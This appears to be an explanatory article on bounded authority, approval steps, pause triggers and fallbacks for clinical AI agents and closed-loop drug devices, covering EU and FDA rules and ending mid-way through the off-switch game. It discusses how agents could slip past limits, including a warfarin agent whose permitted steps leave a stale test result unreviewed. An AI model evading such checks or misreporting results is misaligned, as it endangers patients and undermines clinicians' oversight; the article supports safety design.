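# Limited authority, approval steps and pause mechanisms for AI in high-stakes care

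## What bounded authority and pause mechanisms are

An AI system that handles repeat prescriptions may be allowed to renew a patient's blood-pressure tablets but not to start a new drug or change a dose. To do either, it must refer the case to a doctor and wait for a decision. If the patient's last reading was very high, or the record shows a new medicine that interacts with the old one, the system stops and passes even the renewal to a person. Pilot programs in Utah have tried AI prescribing under limits like these, and engineers have long used similar controls in drug pumps, radiotherapy machines and aircraft.

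*Bounded authority* is a fixed limit on which actions a system may take by itself, for which patients, how large those actions can be, and how often and for how long it may take them. For the tablets, a clinic might allow the system only to renew prescriptions, and only for adults whose dose has not changed in a year, with ninety days' supply at a time and no more than three renewals before a doctor sees the patient. An *approval step* requires the system to wait for a named person to agree before it acts. A *pause trigger* is a condition that makes the system stop acting, hold its last action or hand over to a person. Limits on authority apply however the case looks, but a pause trigger depends on what the system can detect, so a dangerous blood pressure that nobody has measured will not set it off.

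Dinc and Ardic (2026), in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, use the term "bounded autonomy" and set the limits by clinical scope (which conditions and which patients), authority to act (looking something up versus entering an order) and the risk of the decision. In one of their examples, a system that monitors patients after surgery may fetch laboratory results and assess trends by itself, but must consult a clinician before it adjusts a dose or orders a scan. They also want stop points that block unauthorised actions whatever the system recommends, and they would treat a scan ordered outside the system's scope as a violation even if the patient needed it. The limit is therefore a rule about permission, and an auditor can check whether the system followed it without knowing what the right treatment was.

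Limits also differ in how strict they are. A *hard stop* blocks an action outright, while a *soft stop* warns the user and lets them continue. A *bypass* occurs when a person proceeds despite a limit or warning. Many studies of drug alerts call this an "override", but *override* is more useful as a term for a person acting as a safeguard by stopping or replacing what the system is doing.

### Approving and monitoring

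People describe very different arrangements as having "a human in the loop". Some require a person to approve each action before the system takes it. Others let the system act while a person monitors it and may step in. If that person is busy, asleep or looking at another screen, the patient waits when approval is required, but the action goes through when the person is only monitoring.

One system can combine bounded authority with a pause mechanism. Dinc and Ardic sketch a program that follows patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on regular clotting tests. The program compares each result with the target range and looks for an explanation, such as missed doses or a change of diet. It notifies staff immediately of critical values and schedules borderline ones for review. It does all of this under monitoring, but any change of dose needs a person's consent first. Dinc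 and Ardic note that the program could send so many alerts that staff stop reading them, or miss a critical change because its thresholds are set wrong.

Both arrangements are open to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An approver may accept a proposal she has barely read, and a monitor may assume that a patient is safe because the screen shows no alerts. For an approval step, the effect can be measured by the *catch rate*, the share of the system's wrong proposals that the reviewer stops. If a share $e$ of all proposals is wrong and the catch rate is $c$, then a share $e(1-c)$ of all proposals is wrong and gets past the reviewer. For example, if 20 proposals in 1,000 are wrong and the reviewer stops half of them, ten get through. If the catch rate is zero, the approval step adds a delay without reducing the error rate.

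*Delay cost* is the harm or lost benefit from waiting for approval or from a pause. It is the main reason not to require approval for everything.

### What a pause leads to, and why care is a special setting

A pause mechanism has to specify what happens after the system pauses. The *fallback state* is what the system does while paused. For example, a pump might stop delivery or return to a rate that a clinician set beforehand. *Escalation* means passing a case from the system to a clinician for a decision. In the prescription example, the fallback is that no renewal goes out, and escalation puts the request in a doctor's queue. The pause does almost no harm if the doctor reads the queue that afternoon, but it interrupts the treatment it was meant to protect if the request sits there over a long weekend and the patient runs out of tablets.

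In much of industry, stopping a machine makes it safe. When a conveyor belt stops, nobody is injured and only output is lost. Care often has no equivalent safe state, because leaving someone untreated also causes harm, as when a ventilator stops. Choosing the fallback is therefore a clinical decision, and a fallback that is right for a sedative may be wrong for insulin.

Some harm in care is also irreversible, and how much depends on the setting. Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, interviewed a professor of medicine who thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in outpatient primary care, where follow-up gives clinicians a chance to correct errors, but unacceptable in the emergency room, where decisions often cannot be undone. On this view, the same software might deserve wider authority in outpatient primary care than in the emergency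 room.

The patient's ability to object is another safeguard. Most automated services rely on customers to complain when something goes wrong. Sedated patients and infants cannot do this, and a person with advanced dementia may not be able to say what is wrong. A patient in a mental health crisis may object loudly, but staff may attribute the objection to the illness. When this safeguard is missing, the limits on the system and the people around it have to provide that protection instead.

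### From interlocks to clinical agents

These controls are older than AI. By the 1850s, railway engineers were building interlocks, linked levers that made it physically impossible for a signalman to clear trains onto conflicting routes. Aircraft designers later gave early stability systems limited authority. The electronics could move a control surface through only a small part of its travel, so a pilot could overpower a system that failed. In both cases, the machinery enforced the limit even when the person or device choosing the action chose badly.

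Clinical software mostly did without such limits because most of it only gave advice, such as a warning or a risk score, and took no action that needed a boundary. Limits became a pressing question with the *language-model agent*, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. Such an agent can query a patient's record, look up a guideline, run a calculation and draft an order. Dinc and Ardic point out that the sequence may run for hours or days and change in response to intermediate results. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), who review AI in diagnosis in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, similarly conclude that agents that select tests and coordinate workflows increase the need for bounded permissions, audit trails, error recovery and escalation to people.

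Dinc and Ardic propose starting with narrow limits and expanding them through formal validation as the agent proves reliable. This is *staged authority*, in which a system may do more on its own as reviewed cases accumulate. They describe their clinical examples as illustrations, and no controlled trial has tested the framework they use.

Between August and December 2025, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States who build, introduce or use AI in health care. Nearly all said that the systems they knew ran under constant human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One researcher described current systems as "0% autonomous". Another participant described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, the implants that treat movement disorders with electrical pulses. It cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes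 to five. The clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect, an approval step that apparently took little time.

The interviews also revealed reasons for the oversight that have little to do with technical performance. Clinicians remain legally responsible for the outcome, and one participant said that society has no framework for letting something that is sometimes wrong operate in a high-stakes environment. From these findings, Aránguiz Dias and colleagues recommend constraining systems through their architecture and not by policy alone. For the prescription system, a policy limit would be an instruction not to send dose changes to the pharmacy, while an architectural limit would mean that the software has no means of sending them.

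The study's stronger conclusion, that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical care, fits only the newer, agent-like products that the participants had in mind. Insulin pumps that adjust their own delivery without approval for each change had already been on the market for years. The sample also leaned towards academic centres and technical backgrounds, with few frontline clinicians and little representation of patients, and the study relied on participants' accounts of their systems, with no direct observation. It is decent evidence that approval was the normal arrangement for such products in late 2025, but not evidence of whether approval made anyone safer.

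### What European law requires

The European Union has written part of this into law. The AI Act applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. The human oversight rules, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, require providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match each system's risks, level of autonomy and context. Providers may build the measures into the product, specify them for the organisation that uses it, or both.

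The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

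Nearly all of this concerns monitoring and override. Article 14 contains no general approval step. It requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match, with exceptions for policing and border control. A pump that adjusts a drug all night while a nurse watches, with a stop button in reach, could therefore satisfy the article without the nurse approving any of the changes. The article also assumes that a safe state exists, although establishing one is the main difficulty for some treatments.

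None of this applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and sets 2 August 2028 as the starting date for high-risk AI in products that already come under EU safety legislation. White & Case's briefing *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists medical devices among those products. A system on the market before that date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An unchanged device on sale in 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 14 for as long as hospitals use it, unless it is intended for public authorities.

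Article 14 may also apply to devices in a reduced form. Team-NB, the association of European bodies that certify medical devices, has pointed out that the Act's requirements will apply to devices directly for now. But the amendment, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the Commission to limit some requirements, including Article 14, where a product's own safety law protects people equally well. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027. Separately, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), a Commission proposal of December 2025 would make device law the primary framework for medical AI. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has since backed removing requirements that the two laws duplicate, while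 asking for rules on how health institutions oversee high-risk devices. The committee's position does not change the law.

### Five assumptions

The case for these controls, in both law and design proposals, rests on assumptions about how people and machines behave. Five of these assumptions can be tested against evidence.

1. Reviewers catch errors. An approval step protects a patient only if the person at it notices wrong proposals and refuses them, on the two-hundredth case of the week as well as the first.
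2. Pausing is safer than continuing. This depends on the fallback state and on how soon somebody takes over.
3. Reviewed cases are a safe basis for wider authority. A long run of correct renewals is reassuring about ordinary renewals. It may say little about the rare patient for whom a renewal is dangerous.
4. Limits and handovers hold over time. Staff find ways round a limit that slows them down, a redesign can drop an old safeguard, and people who seldom take over may lose the skill to do it.
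5. The limits bind a language model. A mechanical interlock works whether or not the machine has any representation of it. A limit in the form of a written instruction works only if the model follows the instruction, including in cases that its developers never tried.

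## How limits, approvals and pauses work in the control logic

A system with limited authority moves through a sequence of states, and its designers decide what takes it from one to the next. Products use different names, but the sequence is roughly this:

1. Propose. The system works out what it would do next, such as raising an infusion rate or renewing a prescription.
2. Check. Rules compare the proposal with the system's limits.
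3. Act or ask. The system carries out the action, requests approval for it, or drops it because a hard stop forbids it.
4. Monitor. The system follows what happens to the patient.
5. Pause. A trigger fires and the system stops acting on its own proposals.
6. Fall back. The system enters its fallback state and alerts a person.
7. Resume. The system starts proposing again, either by itself or once a person allows it.

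A drug pump may repeat this loop every few seconds, and a prescribing system once every three months. Engineers have worked out the fast version in the most detail and call it *physiologic closed-loop control*. A closed-loop device measures something in the patient's body, such as blood pressure, compares it with a target and adjusts the treatment by itself. The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 sets expectations for these devices, as does *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

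### Setting the limits

A limit on the types of action an AI may take needs a rule for actions that nobody foresaw. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" that applies its rules in a fixed order. Deny rules come first and block dangerous actions unconditionally. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and anything else goes to a person, so an unforeseen action does not go ahead by default. Huang and Zhou sort actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if wrong. A mistaken reminder text does little harm, but nobody can take back a dose of morphine. The scheme comes from work on software agents in general, and Huang and Zhou applied it to health care only as a design exercise.

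A limit on the patient group works only if the system can tell who belongs to the group. The FDA recommends *entrance criteria*, the information a device must have before automatic treatment begins. If a system may treat only adults with healthy kidneys, it should exclude a patient whose kidney test is missing or two years old. Otherwise, patients with the least information on record would pass the check most easily.

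Limits on size and speed are easiest to see in a drug controller. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* describes one that gives remifentanil, a fast-acting opioid, during burn surgery. It keeps the infusion between 0.1 and 1.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute, has a set increment of 0.01 and waits ten seconds after each change. At one increment per change, going from the lowest rate to the highest would take about 18 minutes, long enough for an anaesthetist to notice that the controller was moving the rate in the wrong direction. But the controller can also give ten-second bursts at a higher rate, so the increment alone does not limit how fast the drug reaches the patient.

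Because small doses can add up to a large one, the FDA suggests limiting the total delivered over time and counting drug that the body has not yet responded to toward that total. Otherwise, a controller that detects no effect after two minutes might keep adding a drug that takes ten minutes to work.

Sometimes the control logic needs to limit how fast the patient's condition changes. In many hypertensive emergencies, guidelines call for lowering blood pressure by 20 to 25% in the first hour, because a faster fall can starve organs of blood. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, built this into a computer simulation. They gave the controller intermediate targets along a curve instead of setting the final pressure as the target from the start.

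Duration limits end the system's authority after a set time and can also expose a hidden failure. Suppose the tube carrying a blood-pressure drug has come loose. The patient's blood pressure stays low, so the controller raises the infusion rate to its maximum and keeps it there. The rate is still within the size limit, but hours at the maximum suggest that something is wrong. The FDA wants a device to tell the user when the rate stays at its maximum for longer than expected without the patient reaching the target. One insulin pump goes further and leaves automatic mode after several hours at its maximum or minimum rate, according to *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*.

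### Asking for approval

Nobody can approve every action of a fast system. In Sriram and colleagues' bench test, the monitor sent the controller a reading every five seconds, so asking for approval after each one would mean 720 requests an hour. With devices like this, a clinician approves the target and limits beforehand, and the device acts within those limits without further approval. Slower systems can request approval for individual actions, and the details of those requests matter a good deal.

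An approval request that reads "Increase warfarin to 6 mg?" gives a doctor almost nothing to check. To catch a wrong dose, she needs the last clotting result and its date, the current dose, any interacting drugs and whatever the system could not find out. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) gives a similar list for a clinician who takes over from an AI agent, and adds the agent's earlier actions and unfinished tasks. A fuller request takes longer to read, which slows approval.

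An approval should cover one exact action. If a doctor agrees to 5 mg and the system then revises the order to 6 mg, she has not approved what the pharmacy receives. Software can prevent this by storing the approved order, comparing it with the one about to go out, and sending the order back to her if the patient, drug, dose or timing differs. A broader approval, such as "adjust the dose as needed this week", saves her time but in effect grants the system new authority.

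Approvals also go out of date. A doctor may approve a potassium supplement at nine o'clock based on that morning's blood test, but a new result at noon may show that the patient no longer needs it. A time limit is a crude safeguard, and it works better if relevant new information also cancels the approval, provided the system can recognise that information.

An approval step also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. If the system goes ahead after ten minutes of silence, the approval step has become monitoring, and staff on an overworked ward will approve many actions without knowing it. If the system does nothing, the patient bears any harm from the delay. The system can also pass the request to someone else. Liu and Liu combine the last two options by keeping the agent's permissions restricted and sending the case to a backup service if the first does not confirm that it has accepted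 responsibility. Acknowledging an alert does not count as acceptance, since a person can dismiss a notification without taking on the case.

Huang and Zhou describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face too many prompts click approve by reflex. Allow rules reduce the number of prompts, but only by letting more actions through unreviewed.

### How long there is to ask

How soon harm begins determines whether a system has time to ask for approval. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a monitored patient starts to deteriorate at time zero, and a nurse must approve the correction before the system makes it.

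| Step | Seconds needed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the system recognises the problem | 30 | 30 |
| Notification: the alert reaches the nurse | 60 | 90 |
| Decision: the nurse reads it and decides | 120 | 210 |
| Action: the correction takes effect | 60 | 270 |

If harm begins at 180 seconds, the nurse is still deciding when it starts, and the correction arrives 90 seconds too late. Approval is workable only if

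$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{notify}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Putting the nurse at the bedside would remove the 60 seconds of notification, but the total would still be 210 seconds. With notification as it is, she would have to decide in under 30 seconds, which is too little time for a proper review. In this case the system must act without asking her first. Detection takes 30 seconds and action takes 60, so the correction would take effect at 90 seconds.

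The system does not need wide authority. The designers could let it take one protective action alone, such as stopping a sedative, and require approval for everything else. If harm began only after twenty minutes, there would be plenty of time to get approval and little reason to skip it.

The least reliable part of such a calculation is usually the decision time. An average of 120 seconds may include one nurse who answers in 20 seconds and another who takes ten minutes while treating a cardiac arrest, so a careful designer would plan for slow responses. Wherever a fallback relies on a human response, FDA asks manufacturers to consider the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and to verify that users can respond as the design requires.

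### What sets off a pause

The most familiar trigger for a pause is an out-of-range measurement. *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia (VPIA)* describes a pump that gives 1 mg of morphine when a patient presses a button. The pump pauses if the patient's oxygen saturation or pulse crosses a safety threshold.

Lost data needs its own trigger. If a sensor falls off and the software keeps using the last reading, the patient will appear stable. Conflicting information is harder to handle. One monitor may report a pulse of 45 and another 90, or a child's record may contain two very different weights. The system may be unable to tell which is right, and averaging them could produce a figure that is certainly wrong.

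A person can also ask the system to stop. This trigger should work even when every measurement looks normal, because the person may know something that the sensors cannot detect. Liu and Liu propose letting patients request human review or withdraw permission without having to rely only on the agent they are challenging.

Any automatic trigger involves a tradeoff between false alarms and missed events. A finger sensor often loses its signal when the patient moves, so a pump that paused at every low reading would leave people in pain needlessly. Designers can require the low reading to last for 30 seconds, but that leaves 30 fewer seconds to respond when the reading is real.

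Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden. *Continuous Glucose Monitoring Enables the Detection of Losses in Infusion Set Actuation* reports on software for detecting failures in insulin pump tubing. In data from ten infusion sets at a diabetes camp, the software detected both failures and gave 0.32 false alarms a day. That is about one every three days for one person, but nearly ten a day across thirty people. Two failures are far too few to establish how many the software would miss.

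Nurses usually check patients with morphine pumps at intervals, and this method misses some events. *Safety of Patient-Controlled Analgesia After Surgery in Children And Adolescents* points out that the visit itself rouses the patient and can briefly raise the breathing rate, so a dangerously sedated patient may look well while the nurse is there. Continuous monitoring of oxygen and exhaled carbon dioxide avoids this.

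Automation can hide deterioration too. FDA describes a device that holds a vital sign steady by giving more and more treatment. The ordinary monitor's alarm never sounds because the reading stays normal. A trigger based on the amount of drug delivered could detect the deterioration when one based on blood pressure would not.

### Choosing the fallback

Stopping is usually the safer default for an opioid infusion in a patient who is breathing unaided. Slowed breathing is the most serious complication of patient-controlled opioids. The review of their use in children and adolescents reports an incidence of 2.3% and notes that slowed breathing can lead to respiratory arrest. Stopping the pump may leave the patient in pain, but staff can treat pain once they arrive. They still have to come, because stopping the pump does not remove the morphine already in the body.

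The same fallback could kill a patient in shock who is receiving norepinephrine to maintain blood pressure. The drug's effect fades within minutes, and a patient who depends on it may not have adequate circulation without it. Sriram and colleagues cite studies linking persistent low blood pressure to higher mortality in shock. If the pressure sensor fails, it is generally safer to continue the infusion at a fixed rate and sound an alarm. FDA describes such a fallback, in which a device that loses its sensor notifies the user and keeps delivering the drug at a predetermined level.

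When a sensor fails, the fixed rate can be either the last rate delivered or one a clinician set beforehand. Holding the last rate is risky because the failing sensor may have caused it. If the sensor read falsely low for five minutes before it failed, the controller may have pushed the infusion to its maximum, and holding it there would preserve the error. A rate set beforehand avoids this but can go out of date. Closed-loop insulin systems revert to such a preset rate, and according to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*, a badly set one can leave blood sugar persistently too high or too low.

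A fallback must also remain tolerable until someone has regained control, which takes longer than answering the alarm. Sriram and colleagues cite a study in which intensive care nurses who followed detailed instructions for norepinephrine took a median of 32 minutes to reach their goals for the patient's circulation.

A control system can reduce a treatment instead of stopping it or continuing unchanged. *In silico evaluation of a control system and algorithm* describes a design for intensive care that cuts insulin to a minimum and starts a glucose infusion when blood sugar falls critically low. It never cuts insulin to zero, because a small flow keeps the catheter from blocking and patients with type 1 diabetes need some insulin to avoid ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

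Pausing an AI agent that manages prescriptions does not by itself pause the treatment. If an agent managing a patient's warfarin loses its authority, the patient keeps taking the drug. This avoids a sudden gap in treatment, but the dose may no longer be right.

### Resuming

Some systems restart automatically. The intensive care insulin design returns to normal operation once blood sugar rises above the critical level. The morphine pump restarts with less authority than before, because the minimum interval between doses is longer. This is a sensible compromise when the trigger could have been either a false alarm or the first sign of an overdose.

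Automatic restarts can make a system switch on and off repeatedly. If a pump pauses whenever oxygen saturation falls below 90% and resumes at 90%, it will keep stopping and starting for a patient whose saturation hovers around that level. To prevent this, engineers usually set the resume threshold higher than the pause threshold, or require the reading to stay normal for several minutes.

A restart can also go wrong if someone treated the patient during the pause. For example, the device may have no record of a dose that a nurse gave by hand, and could then exceed its own limit on the total dose. FDA says a device should prompt the user for information about any such treatment before automatic mode resumes.

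Waiting for a person to restore an agent's authority makes sense when the underlying problem may remain after a reading returns to normal. Liu and Liu take the strict position that an agent should never regain authority merely because an indicator has improved. They would require a clinician to restore it and to specify what the agent may do and for how long.

### What the device standards ask for

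IEC 60601-1-10, which the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 2007, covers the analysis, design and testing of closed-loop controllers, including adaptive controllers and neural networks (IEC, 2007). According to the introduction in the edition adopted by the Slovenian standards body (SIST, 2008), classical software validation may not be enough to ensure acceptable risk in all clinical conditions.

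The standard has since been amended a second time. The final draft of that amendment (IEC, 2020) required equipment to display and log the target, the controller's output, the measured variable being controlled and any other patient measurement the controller uses. Manufacturers had to choose the log's detail and length according to the hazards they had identified, and supply a diagram of the system and an explanation of how it works. With such a log, an investigator can work out whether a sensor, a limit or a person failed.

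FDA takes from this standard the term *fallback mode*, for a fallback state that follows a detected fault. It recommends that:

- nothing in the fallback mode should impede a user who needs to take over
- the device should explain why it changed mode, and report how much drug it has given and how the vital signs have moved
- the log should include changes of mode and the number of times clinicians intervened
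- manufacturers should test the device under foreseeable worst-case conditions, such as a lost sensor or a patient whose response to the drug changes

FDA lets manufacturers choose the fallback, reasoning that safe measures differ between patients and settings. Its guidance gives no specific recommendations on the machine-learning aspects of a design and advises manufacturers to discuss those with the agency. Both documents concern devices that measure and control something in the body, so software that renews prescriptions from a patient's record would normally fall outside them.

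### Narrowing permissions before it is too late to correct

Liu and Liu propose a pause mechanism for agents that look after a patient over weeks or months. They are concerned that a series of permitted actions can endanger a patient even when no single action is wrong. In their example, a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, is travelling when a clotting test is due. Under a protocol that clinicians have approved, the agent reschedules the test, continues the dose, reports that the last result was in range and closes the reminder task. If closing the task removes the only reminder, nobody is responsible for the test any more, and the patient keeps taking warfarin based on an ageing result.

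Liu and Liu call the remaining opportunity to correct such a course the *recovery margin*. It depends on the patient's physical reserve, on whether staff can reach and treat the patient in time, and on whether the information is good enough to reveal the problem. They refuse to combine these into one score because a healthy patient may still be in danger if nobody can contact them.

When the margin gets too small, the agent reaches a *reauthorization boundary* and its permissions narrow automatically until a person makes a new decision. The boundary has to come well before correction becomes impossible. The same time budget applies here, but over days. Suppose it may take two days to reach the traveller, two to arrange a test and one to review the result. The permissions would then have to narrow at least five days before the test deadline.

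Past the boundary, the warfarin agent may still contact the patient, track the test and make recommendations, but it may not postpone the test again or change the dose. The test stays on a list of open obligations until someone has reviewed the result. A supervisory service outside the agent applies the rule, and the agent cannot alter the thresholds or its own permissions. The case goes to the anticoagulation clinic, which becomes responsible only after a clinician there has reconstructed what happened and accepted the case.

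This is more demanding than an alarm, because the agent can postpone the test a second time if nobody reads the alarm. Liu and Liu present the framework as conceptual. It is untested, and its thresholds still need to be defined clinically and compared with existing safeguards in trials. Boundaries set too early could overwhelm clinics with handovers and encourage the reflexive approval that the limits were meant to reduce.

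The burden would also fall unevenly. A patient who lives hours from a laboratory has a smaller recovery margin than one who lives next to a hospital, so the agent would lose its permissions soonest where doctors are hardest to reach. Liu and Liu accept that narrowing an agent's authority can do harm when no clinician is available, and they would compare each restriction with the care the patient could realistically get instead. They expect the extra controls to offer little benefit for short tasks that end in a clinician's review, such as drafting an order that a doctor reads the same day.

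## The case for building limits into the system

Supporters of built-in controls want software that cannot take certain actions alone, whatever it recommends, and consider a policy that staff should supervise it insufficient. Several writers on clinical AI governance make this case, as does the American College of Physicians (2026), whose 163,000 members are internists, related specialists and medical students. In June 2026 the College wrote to Utah's Medical Licensing Board about a state pilot in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Doctors were still reviewing the renewals, but the College objected to the stated goal of eventually letting them go out without a doctor's sign-off.

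The College points out that renewing a drug means deciding that it is still appropriate, even though a renewal looks like a routine task that software could take over. That decision can depend on new symptoms, blood tests, other medicines, side effects and whether the patient is taking the drug. The request may also be a doctor's chance to notice that a condition is getting worse. For example, a man who asks for inhalers twice as often as last year may need an examination more than another inhaler.

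### Ability does not confer authority

The College argues that an AI's rate of agreement with doctors on renewal decisions does not by itself establish safety, though supporters of wider authority can cite it as evidence. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous and a program approves all 1,000. It would agree with a perfect doctor 99% of the time and miss every dangerous case. The College therefore wants evaluators to look for missed problems, medication errors, wrongly approved or denied refills, and worse results for underserved groups.

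Even a better test would measure only what a system can do. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes this from "justified authority", which is what the system should be allowed to do given current evidence and conditions. An employee may have the skill and the password to do something and still hold back because the situation calls for a second opinion. Organisations can give people wide permissions partly because professional duty, supervision and the fear of losing a job restrain them. Shajari argues that software does not inherently have these restraints, so organisations need explicit limits instead.

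The contrast explains why a good test score is not enough, though it is easy to exaggerate, since some doctors fail to hold back and developers can train a model to refer doubtful cases. Shajari also wants authority to shrink when conditions change, even if the software has not. For example, a hospital that switches to a new laboratory machine might suspend a dosing program's authority until someone has checked that the program still works with the new results. Shajari tested the mechanism only in simulated trading, so the results are not evidence about patients.

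Medical benchmarks give some support to the distinction between reasoning about treatment and carrying it out. Liu and Liu cite a study of AMIE, a research system whose overall management reasoning was no worse than that of primary care physicians in simulated cases spanning several visits. They also cite PhysicianBench, where the best agent completed 46% of 100 long tasks in electronic health records. The results are not directly comparable, but a hospital that let a system place orders because it reasoned well about treatment would be relying on a skill the AMIE study did not test. On another benchmark, PatientAgentBench, agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks, but their scores for triage quality ranged from 32% to 88%.

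Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, treat autonomy as a "bounded, revocable permission". In their design for osteoporosis care, a component that has passed its tests first runs silently, without affecting patients, while staff record what it would have done and how often clinicians disagreed. A prospective study follows, with clinicians still in charge, and then monitored use. Success at one stage does not authorise the next. The researchers propose this design but do not claim to have validated its components.

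### Checking before acts that cannot be undone

Reviewing an irreversible action before it is carried out keeps both options open, because an order that a reviewer wrongly holds back can often still go out an hour later. This argument is weaker when delay can also do permanent harm, as when a patient with septic shock needs antibiotics.

In *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a review of 21 articles, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest assigning authority by clinical risk and reversibility, much as Huang and Zhou do for software agents. An agent could draft documents or retrieve information with considerable freedom. A clinician would confirm its interpretations, and anything with high stakes for diagnosis, treatment or safety would need explicit authorisation. *Generative AI Needs a Pilot* proposes a similar division for primary care. Nurses would check AI output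 first, but medication changes, diagnoses and executable orders would still go to an authorised clinician.

Such limits still allow a lot of automation. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), an AI assistant at the health system WellSpan handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month with no clinician present, within a tightly bounded scope.

Sorting actions by reversibility is hard. Liu and Liu distinguish whether staff can undo an action from whether they can still get the patient's care back on course. An irreversible action may be tolerable if someone is watching and a remedy exists, and a reversible one may be dangerous if nobody notices it in time. For example, a doctor can correct a false allergy entry in a patient's record, but by the time anyone discovers it, other doctors may have chosen drugs because of it. One participant interviewed by Aránguiz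 Dias and colleagues warned that letting AI write patient histories straight into permanent records would, at sufficient scale, lead to "terrible mistakes" that severely affected lives.

### Limits that people can inspect

*Governing Actions, Not Agents (2026)* gives an example of a limit on prescribing controlled drugs. Before an order can go out, the agent must collect digitally signed statements from three sources: the health record, a drug-interaction service and a service that checks the prescriber's licence. Each statement applies to one proposed order and expires. A separate program verifies the signatures and permits the order only if the interaction check is clear, the licence is valid and covers that class of drug, and the patient is at least 18. The agent cannot satisfy the rule just by claiming that these conditions are met.

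A pharmacist can read a rule written into a program and object to it. A tester can submit an order for a 17-year-old, or one with an expired licence, and see whether the program refuses it. With a language model, the tester can only try examples of such orders and hope that the model handles the untried ones the same way.

Xu and colleagues want every rule to have a named owner, a readable reason, supporting evidence and a fallback. One of their rules would block a CT screening tool when the scanner settings fall outside the tool's validated range. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents (2026)* describes a clinical agent that can choose only from predefined options. The agent records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave each option, so a clinician can see the basis for a proposed order before approving, changing or rejecting it. The evaluation was retrospective,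 so it could not show whether clinicians would use the record or patients would benefit.

Being able to inspect a limit is useful only as far as the limit covers the danger. The prescribing rule can stop an opioid order for a child, but it cannot determine whether an adult with back pain should have an opioid. Xu and colleagues concede that their controls cannot make an unvalidated model safe. Shajari similarly accepts that a written requirement protects nobody if the system cannot reliably observe or enforce it. The argument is therefore strong for ruling out particular bad actions but much weaker for ensuring good choices among the remaining actions.

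### A person who answers for the decision

Brown and Yamoah (2026) say in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* that a clinician who reviews and endorses an AI's output remains accountable for it. Without such a review, they argue, accountability becomes unclear and the patient has no recourse. One of their cases is software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, where radiologists are scarce. Patients may receive a result that no radiologist or clinical officer has reviewed. If the software misses active disease, a patient may go home untreated and infect others. Brown and Yamoah say these patients are not told that AI read the X-ray and have no formal way to ask a person to check it.

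Brown and Yamoah call human override a "non-negotiable structural requirement" and want buyers to check for it before signing a contract. A system fails their test, however accurate it is, if neither a patient nor a clinician can stop an output from taking effect until a person has reviewed it. In places they seem to want a person to review every output, and elsewhere only a way to request a review. Review on request is more practical where radiologists are scarce, since mandatory review could mean that many people get no screening. But it helps only patients who know that software was involved, so Brown and Yamoah also want its use disclosed.

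Xie and colleagues describe a harder problem with several AI agents working together. One agent's mistake can become the next one's input, and there may be no single output that explains the harm. The developer, hospital and clinician can then each blame someone else. An approval step at least establishes who made the final decision.

Requiring a signed approval has the benefit of identifying a responsible person, even if she catches no errors. The need for accountability therefore does not show that approval makes patients safer.

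### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal argument for deferring to a person. It examines whether a robot would have any reason to leave its off switch working. In the model, the robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. A designer deciding whether to include an approval step faces much the same choice.

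Let $U$ be the value of a proposed action to the patient, with doing nothing worth 0. The system does not know $U$, only how likely its possible values are. Acting at once is worth the average, $E[U]$. A perfect reviewer knows $U$, allows the action if it helps and stops it if it harms. The result is then $U$ or 0, whichever is larger, so deferring is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0,

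$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],\,0)$$

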